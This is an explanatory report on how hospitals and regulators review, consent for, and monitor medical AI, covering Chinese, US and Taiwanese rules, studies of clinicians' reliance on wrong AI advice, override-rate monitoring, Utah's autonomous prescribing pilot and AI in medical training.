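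The radiologist files a plan, an assessment of the ethical risks, and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The plan covers the project's purpose, funding, algorithm, data sources, testing methods and intended patients. The assessment includes measures for monitoring the risks and for emergencies. The draft also called for applicants to assess the risks of misuse and abuse. The final text mentions only the expected use, but a careful committee will still ask about misuse.

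The 2023 rules, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), require a committee of at least seven members, including people of different genders and some from outside the organisation. The AI measures add that the committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members, covering each kind of expertise, must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those attending must support the decision. Outside advisers may speak but not vote.

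The committee has to consider six subjects:

- Human well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: whether the choice of training data and the design are reasonable, and what prevents bias. The radiologist should show how many of her scans come from people with scarred lungs.
- Control: whether the system copes with unusual conditions, and whether users can step in.
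- Transparency: whether the applicant discloses the system's purpose, workings and risks, and tries to make its results explainable.
- Traceability: whether logs record what happened to the data and the model at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- Privacy: whether the project protects personal data well enough. The draft did not list this as a separate subject.

None of these measures includes a limit on how many cancers a reader may miss or how large a gap between groups of patients may be, so two committees could reach different decisions on the same file.

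The committee normally has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, but it can extend the deadline for complex cases. It can approve the project, require changes and then review it again, or refuse it. The Chinese text requires a fresh review for the second outcome, although Geopolitechs translates it as "approval after modification". The radiologist has three working days to appeal, and if her reasons are good enough, the committee must decide again within seven working days.

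### Faster and slower routes

Two committee members can review a project under a simplified procedure if its risks are no greater than those of everyday life, if it makes a small change to an approved plan without worsening the balance of risk and benefit, or if it is due for a routine follow-up and hasn't changed much. The case goes to a full meeting if either member objects, has doubts or disagrees with the other. In a public emergency, such as an epidemic, a committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours.

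Some projects need a second review by a government-organised panel of experts. The annex translated by Geopolitechs lists three kinds: systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can sway public opinion; and highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk. An autonomous prescriber would almost certainly belong to the third kind, but a system that reads lung scans and has every result checked by a radiologist probably would not. The consultancy Cisema, in *China's New AI Ethics Measures Increase Scrutiny of High-Impact AI* (2026), also concludes that health-related AI isn't automatically on the list.

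For a listed project, the hospital's committee reviews first. A provincial authority or ministry then convenes a panel of at least five leading specialists, together with experts in ethics and law. Panel members may not re-examine a project that their own committee reviewed. The panel has 30 days to respond, after which the committee makes the final decision. The two stages can therefore take two months or more. The hospital may be able to skip the panel if another approval or registration procedure, such as the one for generative AI services, already checks for ethical compliance.

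Committees must normally follow up on approved projects at least every 12 months, or every six months for listed projects, and they can suspend or end a project. Between follow-ups, the project leader must report any change in the risks.

It is too early to know whether the measures keep bad systems away from patients. The industry ministry launched a pilot programme only in May 2026, in regions that already host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

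### What approval as a medical device settles

When a regulator approves a program as a medical device, it accepts the maker's evidence for a stated use and allows the maker to sell the program for that use. A hospital still doesn't know how the program will perform on its own scanners and patients, or whether its staff will use it properly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and this route doesn't require a trial showing that patients do better.

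Many programs have not been examined by a regulator. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that the FDA has chosen to focus its enforcement on automated AI that works without a physician. A US committee should therefore ask whether any regulator has examined the program, and for what use. If the regulator cleared it to mark nodules for a radiologist, the clearance doesn't support using it to decide which scans a radiologist can skip.

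Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare advises hospitals to check whether a generative AI system counts as a medical device because its main function is to diagnose or treat disease, and to ask Taiwan's food and drug regulator if they are unsure. In China, device approval and ethics review are separate. Cisema notes that the 2026 measures create no new route to market, so an ethics committee's approval doesn't permit a company to sell a program. A company with device approval may still need an ethics review for its next development project.

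### The hospital committee in the United States

The best-known US guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health care organisations and technology companies. It recommends that each hospital have a formal structure for overseeing AI, led by someone with technical expertise. The oversight team may include executives, clinicians, and specialists in compliance, computing, safety and privacy, as well as representatives of staff and patients. It can be part of an existing committee and should report regularly to the hospital's board.

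Before buying a program, a hospital should ask the supplier how it tested the program for the intended use, how it looked for bias and in which groups, and whether it will test or adjust the program on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. The hospital should also check the program for bias using its own data, alone or with the supplier. The guidance covers scheduling and billing software as well as clinical tools, with closer checks for tools that affect decisions about care.

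Unlike China's measures, the guidance sets no quorum, voting rule, list of possible decisions or deadline. It recommends notifying patients "when appropriate" and getting their consent "where and when relevant". Palmieri and colleagues observe that those words leave the hard questions unanswered. A hospital that adopts the guidance still has to write down who can refuse a program and what happens when a department head has already promised to buy it.

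On 27 May 2026, the Coalition for Health AI (2026) published detailed playbooks on eight subjects, including risk assessment and supplier management. In early June, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, it certifies hospitals and health systems, not individual AI products. A certificate therefore means that the hospital has a procedure for reviewing software, and a patient shouldn't take it as an evaluation of the program that examined her scan.

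The Joint Commission considered prescribing who must sit on the committee but decided against it for the sake of small hospitals. William Walders, its chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that in some of them the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. The decision is realistic, but a certified hospital may therefore have nobody on its committee who can question a supplier's statistics. The certification does require some kind of register of AI products and a way to track changes to them.

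### Taiwan's checklist

Taiwan's guideline on generative AI is the most practical of the three for a hospital that buys software. It has nine points, five of which come before routine use. The hospital lists its systems and grades their risks, checks the law, assesses security and data protection, tests the system with the hospital's own records and routines, and agrees on terms with the supplier. A committee or a single person can be in charge, and hospitals can share experts.

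A high-risk system should start in an isolated test environment and then move to a limited trial in one department. Before the trial, the hospital sets "go/no-go" criteria, the results that would justify expanding or pausing the trial. For a program that drafts discharge letters, for example, the hospital might decide to expand only if doctors find a wrong drug or dose in fewer than one draft in 500, and to pause after any error that reaches a patient. Setting these figures in advance makes it harder for an enthusiastic department to dismiss a bad result. At each stage, the hospital reassesses the risks and gives a new internal approval.

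The contract should require the supplier to disclose which language model it uses, the model's version and main limitations, and how the supplier will announce updates. The hospital should also be able to return to the previous version, or to manual work, if an update goes wrong.

| | China's measures | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Taiwan's guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes | No | No |
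| What it covers | AI research and development with ethical risks | AI tools that hospitals use | Generative AI in hospitals and clinics, except devices and agents |
| Who reviews | A committee of at least seven, or a service centre | A team the hospital designs | A committee or one responsible person |
| Main evidence | Project plan and risk assessment | Supplier's tests, checked on local data | Risk list, legal and data checks, local tests |
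| Time limit | 30 days, plus 30 for listed projects | None | None |
| After approval | Follow-up within 12 months, or six if listed | Monitoring according to risk | Monitoring, and a way back to the old version |

### When a trial run becomes research

A hospital that tests a program to decide whether to use it is doing quality control. If it designs the test to learn something that applies elsewhere, it is doing research, and patients may have to consent. This is roughly the distinction in US federal rules, which define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The same test can serve both purposes, so its design and aim matter more than what the hospital calls it.

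A trial run can count as use. Under Taiwan's guideline, a test that involves real patient data or takes place in a real clinic or ward is already part of introducing the system, so the hospital should review it first. China's 2023 rules require an ethics review of scientific activities that use people's personal data, even if nobody touches a patient.

Consent is hardest to arrange when researchers assign whole groups to AI or to ordinary care. In one common design, half the doctors in a hospital use the AI program and half don't. Taiwan's health ministry explains who counts as a research subject in such studies in *臺灣 AI 臨床研究倫理審查常見問題說明* ("Ethics review of AI clinical research in Taiwan: common questions"). If the study only observes whether the program changes what doctors prescribe, and collects no private patient data, the doctors are the subjects and their consent is usually enough. If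 the study records patient outcomes, such as deaths or days in hospital, or if the program directly affects patients' health risks, the patients are subjects too.

Even then, according to the ministry, a committee can usually waive individual consent if asking every patient is impracticable, the waiver does not harm patients' rights, and the risk is minimal, with the doctor making the decision and the program's advice in line with accepted care. The hospital then often puts up a notice saying that a study is under way, that the doctor may consult AI, and that patients can raise concerns.

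The ministry describes the risk in such trials as usually minimal because the program supplies only information. As a general rule, this understates the risk, because a doctor relying on wrong information can send home a patient with an undetected cancer. For the lung-nodule reader, waiving consent is reasonable if radiologists read every scan in full in both groups. If they skipped the scans that the program left unmarked in one group, the patients in that group would bear a new risk, and each of them should be asked for consent.

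The ministry also reports a US proposal to treat routine testing of AI as quality improvement, with simpler consent, if the data are secure and the program stays within the standard of care. This would spare hospitals unnecessary paperwork, but it would also give them a reason to label a study quality improvement. The research ethics committee should decide whether a project qualifies before the first patient takes part.

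### Consent when scans train a program

China's most specific rules on this subject are in *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引* ("Ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging research"), which a subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee published in August 2026. They cover work on algorithms, product development and clinical testing. Researchers must get participants' written consent, using a form and procedure that an ethics committee has approved. Where necessary, they should use dynamic consent, which lets participants revisit their choice as the project changes.

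The committee can waive consent for past scans if the people who provided the data have signed a consent form, the researchers have anonymised the scans, and the project meets the national rules on research involving people. On this wording, the waiver saves researchers from asking for consent a second time, but it doesn't clearly help a hospital whose former patients never signed a form. According to Taiwan's health ministry, US ethics boards have more discretion because they can waive consent when it would be impracticable to find the patients, such as ten thousand people treated a decade ago.

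The joint US guidance notes that HIPAA no longer protects patient records once the identifying details have been properly removed. A company can train a program on these records without the patients' permission, unless another law or a contract forbids it. The guidance therefore advises hospitals to specify in their contracts what a company may do with the data, forbid it from re-identifying anyone, and keep the right to audit the company.

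The Chinese guidelines also require researchers to let participants withdraw their consent, at any time according to Xinhua. The guidelines don't explain what withdrawal means once a program has learned from someone's scan. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the program a little at a time, in response to all the scans together, so the finished program doesn't normally contain a patient's scan as a file that someone could delete.

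If a patient withdraws after a program has been trained on her scan, researchers can still delete the scan from their collection and leave it out of the next version. Removing its influence from the current version completely would mean retraining the program without it, which is expensive and produces a new version that needs new tests. Quicker methods, called machine unlearning, are meant to cancel the influence of particular examples, but it is hard to prove that they have worked. If the researchers have anonymised the scans to protect patients' privacy, they can't tell which one to delete, so she can no longer withdraw it.

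A consent form should explain this before she signs. For example:

> You can change your mind at any time. We will then delete your scan and not use it to train later versions. We can't remove what the program has already learned from it. On 1 March we will permanently separate the scans from patients' names, and after that we won't be able to find yours.

The European Health Data Space, created by EU Regulation 2025/327, will let researchers and companies with a permit reuse health records for research, including training AI, without asking each patient. They will have to use the records in a secure computing environment. Patients will be able to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and to reverse that choice later. Member states may allow exceptions to the opt-out for some important public purposes. Most of the rules on reuse are due to apply from March 2029.

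Researchers in a Chinese imaging study therefore need a patient's consent before they use her scan, whereas in Europe a patient's data can be used unless she knows she can opt out and does so. The European opt-out doesn't stop projects that already have permits. A company that obtained its permit in April can go on using a patient's records for that project even if she opts out in May. Hospitals should tell patients about the opt-out early, because it protects them much better before their data reach a training set.

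### How review fails

Committees sometimes approve systems that none of their members understand. *医学人工智能研究伦理审查实施路径探析* ("Exploring how to carry out ethics reviews of medical AI research"), a Chinese study of review practice, recommends bringing in specialists in software engineering and computer science. China's 2023 measures require such expertise, but a hospital may have only one suitable person, who probably helped to build the system. The measures also oblige members with a conflict of interest to step aside, which would leave the committee without its specialist. The hospital should recruit a specialist from elsewhere or use a service centre.

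The chair can test whether a committee is ready to vote by asking its members how many cancers the program would miss, and how many false alarms it would raise, among the hospital's next 1,000 patients. If nobody can work this out from the file, either the file is missing information or the members lack the expertise to interpret it.

Other committees understand the evidence but have only what the supplier provides. Palmieri and colleagues cite research which found that, among US hospitals using AI, 61% had tested a program's accuracy on their own data and only 44% had tested for bias. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many can't afford such tests. Even if the supplier reports its figures honestly, they may not apply locally, as with the mammogram program at the two London services.

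Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat this work, since hospitals rely on a state licence rather than examining every doctor themselves. CHAI has proposed private laboratories that would test programs for everyone. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics fear that a group with many industry members could protect the dominant suppliers. Taiwan's health ministry has set up a public alternative, a centre that collects patient data balanced by region and population group to test programs independently. A small hospital could rely on such a centre for the comparison between groups and run only a short local test of its scanners and routines.

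Updates can also go unreviewed. China's measures require annual follow-ups, so a supplier that releases a new version every month could issue twelve between two of them. The project leader must report changes in risk, but she may not notice them, or may in good faith consider each update minor. US law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a device. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new application, and the hospital may not learn of them.

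Taiwan's health ministry notes that engineers may adjust a program daily while they build it, so requiring a central committee to approve one fixed plan would stop the work. It suggests flexible, continuing review by a single hospital's committee during development, and a fixed version during testing. A hospital that buys software can also separate fixed versions from later changes. Its approval should name the version it tested, and its contract should forbid the supplier to install another without notice. When an update arrives, staff can run the old and new versions on the same scans and send the differences to the committee. Two members can approve a corrected spelling mistake in a menu, but a version that marks different nodules needs a full committee meeting.

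## Checking the system's output and performance in use

When a committee approves a system, it usually assumes that a clinician will catch the system's mistakes. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this check, but argues that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. Agreeing with the software is less work than overriding it, even for a doctor who is confident in her own view. In one example, a specialist judges a thyroid nodule harmless, but the software marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the mark, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to record her reasons, reassure the patient, and face the consequences if the software was right.

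Researchers can test this control by giving clinicians advice that is wrong on purpose and counting how many follow it.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test, a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which taught them to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the physicians the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

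Physicians given sound suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. These averages understate the harm of a wrong suggestion, because the second group also received sound advice in three cases. If the planted errors did not affect scores in those three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the others.

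The trial had no group working without AI and no group of physicians who hadn't taken the course, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone or whether the course helped. It does show that a hospital can't assume that staff who have taken a course will catch errors.

A program can raise doctors' average accuracy and still mislead them in particular cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time on their own and 82.6% of the time with a language model. But when their own answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their answer only 64.6% of the time. They resisted 92% of wrong advice without a supporting citation, but only 35% of wrong advice with one.

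Doctors may find it even harder to notice what a program has missed, because an unmarked scan gives them nothing to question. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary screening.

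*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* found a similar pattern. The software greatly improved readers' overall performance, but they followed it in 70% of cases where it missed a finding and 76% of cases where it reported one that wasn't there.

Some doctors who repeat an AI's mistake would have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this by running the AI in the background even when doctors couldn't see it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of cases. When it was wrong and hidden, they still matched in 38.8% of cases, because hard cases misled both. The 17-point difference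 could be due to chance. The AI helped overall, with doctors including the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of cases with it and 62.3% without it. The paper's listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on AI advice in African primary care. Evaluators judged 115 of roughly 1,470 responses potentially harmful, 37 of them seriously so. Clinicians appeared to adopt this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. They did not act on it in the other 48, fewer than half of the total.

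But clinicians don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, which found that they relied little on AI advice. In the paper's own pilot study, the participants, who were mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though on average they trusted them less than the correct ones.

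Patients can still benefit from AI when doctors check its output imperfectly. Sánchez cites a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. Doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. A hospital can reasonably use a program that helps on balance, but it shouldn't rely on the doctor's review to catch all the program's errors.

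### What reduces the errors

The usual advice is for doctors to form a view before looking at the system's output. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* recommends this for high-risk decisions. It also warns doctors not to treat a system's agreement as independent confirmation, because doctor and system may both be relying on the same incomplete data.

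There is limited evidence for the common advice that clinicians should make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then saw the AI's. They corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses but also abandoned some correct ones. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared the two orders directly. Clinicians scored 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when they saw the AI's opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when they saw it second. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial measured overall accuracy, not how often clinicians caught a wrong suggestion.

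It is still worthwhile for a doctor to form a view before seeing the program's answer, if she writes it down. The record then shows when she gave up a correct diagnosis because of the program, which nobody can reconstruct if she saw its answer at the start. A radiologist could enter "nodule, right upper lobe" before switching on the program's marks, which takes a few seconds.

Warnings may help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students played clinicians classifying tissue samples, and those told about the risk of error adopted less of the AI's bias. However, the students' average age was 18, which makes them a poor substitute for radiologists. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong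 advice. But in a 2023 mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the supposed AI was wrong.

The form of the output probably also matters. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something the doctor can inspect, such as a spot on a scan. A fluent diagnosis is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the results on citations. A citation makes advice look checked, but it protects the patient only if the doctor opens the source and confirms that it supports the claim. Citations are still worth showing, because in the study of 46 physicians they also raised acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%.

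### Six rules for doctors

In September 2026 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published six rules for doctors who use AI. The article is an opinion piece by Sokol, according to Sánchez, so the rules do not bind anyone. The Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Шесть правил безопасного использования ИИ в работе врача* (2026) ("Six rules for the safe use of AI in a doctor's work") summarises them:

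1. Know the system. The doctor should check that it suits the task and that the hospital has approved it, and should be able to explain to a patient why she uses it.
2. Protect patients' data. She should never enter details that could identify a patient into a public or unapproved system.
3. Check what went in. A reliable system can give a wrong answer if the record it received was wrong or incomplete, especially where software copied the data automatically.
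4. Tell the patient. Doctors in England have no duty to do so, but it is better to. If the patient objects, the doctor should look for a way to proceed without AI, or explain why there isn't one.
5. Record the use. The notes should name the system and describe where and how the doctor used it.
6. Check what came out. The doctor remains responsible, and the purpose of using AI is better and safer care.

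The article also warns that doctors can face criticism for failing to use AI when they should have, as well as for using it badly.

The third rule is easy to overlook and may be the most useful. If a patient's record contains an outdated drug list, a program can recommend something dangerous even when its reasoning is sound, and a doctor who checks only the reasoning will miss the problem.

Under the sixth rule, doctors should take particular care when the output conflicts with their own judgment. But a plausible wrong answer may never seem to conflict with it, especially if the doctor reads the answer before forming her own view. If the program marks nothing on the X-ray of the woman with the cough, and the radiologist glances at the unmarked image and agrees, the radiologist has no conflict to investigate. Sokol's further advice, as Sánchez reports it, partly addresses this problem. A doctor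 should be able to give reasons for accepting a recommendation, as well as for rejecting one, beyond the fact that the system produced it.

### What an override rate can show

A hospital can't run an experiment on every program, but it can count how often clinicians override each one's advice. Suppose a program gives wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians override it 10 times. Even if every override corrected an error, the clinicians caught at most 20% of the errors and missed the other 40.

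The true figure may be lower, because an override can itself be a mistake. If the clinicians rejected good advice in four of the ten overrides, they caught six errors, missed 44 and added four of their own. Patients would then have received 48 wrong decisions, only two fewer than if the clinicians had always followed the program's advice.

| | Advice was wrong | Advice was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
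| Clinician overrode it | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Clinician followed it | 44 | 946 | 990 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Nobody knows at the time which cases the program gets wrong, but the hospital can estimate the error rate from its own tests before installation. If the program was wrong in about 5% of those cases and clinicians now override 1%, most errors are probably getting through, unless the program has improved or the cases have become easier. An override rate of 5% would not prove that clinicians are catching the errors, since they might be overriding correct results.

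For this reason Sánchez advises against using the override rate alone to measure performance. The rate may be low because the program is accurate or because staff approve everything, and it may be high because staff are tired of false alarms and dismiss them unread. To distinguish these explanations, a second clinician should review a sample of the cases where staff accepted the advice, as well as those where they overrode it, without seeing the program's output. In the example, a random 100 of the 990 accepted cases would contain four or five errors on average.

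The count of overrides also has to include findings the program missed. A radiologist who finds a cancer on a scan the program left unmarked has overridden the program, even though there was no mark to dismiss. The reporting software should let her record the miss as easily as she dismisses a mark, or the hospital will undercount the errors that matter most.

### Monitoring after installation

An individual doctor would struggle to notice that a program is failing. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work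 out either figure.

Physicians may not learn from experience that an AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into those who would respond strongly to a drug and those who wouldn't. Both groups responded equally well, and the physicians saw the result of each treatment, but they still struggled to learn that the sorting was wrong.

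Li and colleagues propose that each hospital calculate an AI program's accuracy separately for each group of patients, along with how often it misses disease and raises false alarms. Hospitals would share the totals, but not patient records, to help assess groups too small for any one hospital to assess alone. Software would also compare current patients and scores with earlier ones to detect drift, and send an alert when a measure crossed a set threshold. The scheme is untested, and smaller hospitals may lack the staff to run it, though they could start with a spreadsheet.

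The lung-nodule reader from the earlier example shows how this might work. It finds 92% of cancers, marks about 12% of scans, and meets 20 cancers in every 1,000 patients. Suppose the hospital does 200 scans a week. Before the program goes live, the hospital could agree on these limits, which are invented:

| What staff track | How soon it can show a problem | When the hospital pauses the program |
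|---|---|---|
| Share of scans marked | A week | Above 18% or below 6% |
| Misses among the last 50 confirmed cancers | Several months | Eight or more |
| Misses in one group of patients | A year or longer | Eight or more among 50 cancers, for that group only |
| Incident reports | The same day | Any serious harm the program may have contributed to |

The share of scans the system marks is available immediately and often changes when something else has changed, though it doesn't measure accuracy. Tracking it would have revealed the jump at the two London breast-screening services. Missed cancers are a better measure, but they take longer to count. It takes about three months of scanning to encounter 50 cancers, and a missed one may not be discovered until long after that.

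A threshold also has to allow for chance. A program that still finds 92% of cancers will miss eight or more out of 50 about 4% of the time by chance. If its sensitivity has fallen to 80%, it will miss that many about 81% of the time. A limit of six misses would catch the decline more often but would also stop a sound program in about one batch out of five. The hospital has to choose between these errors, and it should do so before it comes to favour a particular program.

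Incident reports reveal problems that aggregate figures hide, such as a result that went to the wrong patient. A useful report gives the program's version, the data it received, its output, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. Staff should report near misses too. Li and colleagues observe that few institutions have procedures for monitoring or responding to incidents. Without them, a nurse who notices something odd may tell only a colleague.

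The hospital should name a person on each shift who can switch the program off without waiting for a committee. That person needs to know how work will continue while it is off, which patients are waiting for a result, and who will tell the manufacturer. The program should return to use only after the committee has seen an explanation of the fault and the results of a new test.

### When the system acts before a doctor does

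All these checks depend on a clinician seeing the output before it affects the patient. An autonomous system removes that step, and Utah is testing this with prescriptions. Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, notes that the state first let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. A second pilot, with Nolla Health, began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit.

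*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot in which the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, they review the decisions after the AI has made them, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

Suppose the AI makes a wrong decision for 1% of patients. The chance that 100 prescriptions in a row are sound is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the physician has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one error in the first stage. The table gives the chances for other numbers of patients and for a rarer error, assuming one prescription per patient and a physician who recognises every error. The weekly sample of 20 is invented.

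| Prescriptions reviewed | Chance of seeing an error that affects 1 in 100 | Chance of seeing an error that affects 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 63% | 10% |
| First 500 | 99% | 39% |
| One weekly sample of 20 | 18% | 2% |
| Fifteen weekly samples of 20 | 95% | 26% |

If an error affects 1% of patients, the pilot will almost certainly have revealed it by the 500th patient. But about four of the five expected errors would fall among patients 101 to 500, who may already be using the wrong treatment when the physician reviews their cases. Even if the physician finds no errors in the first stage's 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

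The weekly samples are the weakest part. If a software update raised the error rate to 1% after the 500th patient, weekly samples of 20 would probably miss the increase for several weeks. The physicians may also overlook errors, as they did in the experiments. If they recognise only half of the errors, the chance of detecting the 1% error rate in the first 100 patients falls from 63% to 39%.

The AMA's objections concern autonomous prescribing in general. Its chief executive, John Whyte, argued in a newspaper article responding to Utah's experiment, which Henry quotes, that physicians must be able to trust that such systems have passed rigorous evaluation before they enter patient care. Delegates also want autonomous tools to preserve continuity of care and to have auditable data on safety and efficacy. Existing AMA policy, which Tyroch reprints, calls for a "qualified human" in most medical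 decisions, meaning a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Nolla's first stage meets that standard, but the later stages don't, because the physician is involved only after the decision or not at all. Tyroch's own resolution, put to the AMA's section for doctors in private practice, goes further and asks for model legislation against using AI to replace physicians in prescribing.

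The AMA represents doctors, whose work these systems would replace, so its arguments deserve more weight than its authority. Its strongest argument is about continuity of care. A program that assesses only a patient's skin and her answers to a questionnaire may miss that she is trying to become pregnant, which matters because doctors avoid some acne creams in pregnancy.

One argument for the pilot is its narrow scope. Acne is common and rarely dangerous, a cream usually does less harm than a pill, and a patient who can't easily see a doctor may otherwise go untreated. Programs for diabetic eye disease also provide a precedent for autonomous medicine. In a trial that Sánchez cites, one had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% among 900 people with diabetes.

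A bolder argument is that the doctor's check may make decisions worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI alone did better on complex reasoning tasks than people using the same AI. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, the older model GPT-4 scored 92% on written cases by itself, while physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without. However, a prescriber has to find out the facts that written cases supply. The result supports testing autonomous systems but does not show that this system is safe.

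Public opinion gives the pilot limited support. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports a Pew survey, published in October, in which most Americans were content for AI to refill prescriptions. A refill, as in Utah's earlier pilot, continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, whereas Nolla's AI chooses the treatment.

Much of the dispute is about whether to gather evidence before an AI system works autonomously or while it does. The eye-disease program went through a prospective trial, while Utah is gathering some of its evidence as it loosens supervision. The state could get the same information more safely by having physicians approve all of the first 500 prescriptions in advance. At two minutes each, the extra 400 approvals would take a physician about 13 hours.

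The weekly checks could also focus on the patients for whom the AI is most likely to make errors. Suppose it errs only in patients with complicated histories, who make up 5% of the total, and gets one in five of their prescriptions wrong. The overall error rate is again 1%, and a random sample of 20 prescriptions has an 18% chance of including an error, compared with 99% for a sample of 20 drawn only from patients with complicated histories.

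## Training doctors and students to use AI responsibly

Most checks on medical AI depend on a doctor who can tell when a program is wrong. Doctors have traditionally developed this judgment by examining patients, committing to a diagnosis and finding out whether they were right. A student can now get a plausible diagnosis from AI before thinking about the case. Medical schools therefore have to teach students to use AI without letting it replace the practice that makes them good doctors.

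### Where harm can begin in medical education

The most serious risk is that a student never learns to judge a case alone. This differs from *deskilling* in its usual sense, which *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines as the decline of a clinician's existing skills because automation leaves her less independent practice. A student who has always used AI has no earlier skill to lose, so her teachers can't detect the problem by comparing her with her earlier performance.

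Training can also expose patients' data. In *From "teaching by word and deed" to "intelligent mentorship"* (2026), a review of medical education in China, Hou, Chen and Guo warn that teaching platforms hold patients' and students' records, which can leak through cloud services or other companies' software. A student can leak data more simply, by pasting a patient's history into a public chatbot to prepare a presentation. Deleting the name may not be enough, because "a 34-year-old firefighter with a rare muscle disease" could identify the patient to anyone in the same town. A school that bans public chatbots should offer an approved system, or students under pressure will be tempted to ignore the ban.

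Written work has become weaker evidence of what a student knows. Hou and colleagues note that early versions of ChatGPT passed the US medical licensing examination and that later ones beat the average medical student on several assessments. A polished case report therefore doesn't show that the student could have diagnosed the patient.

Teachers can create the same problem if they use a chatbot to write a fluent description of a student nobody has observed. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which accredits US MD programmes, calls for a written description of each student's performance in every required course where teachers have enough contact to write one (*Functions and Structure of a Medical School*, 2026).

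Teachers also use AI to write examinations. *What Are the Opportunities and Challenges of Using AI in Medical Education* (Ngo, 2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT wrote 50 multiple-choice questions in about 20 minutes. Professors took over 200 minutes, and the overall quality did not differ significantly. The time saved is useful, but a whole class can learn the same mistake from one wrong answer key, so a teacher still has to check every question.

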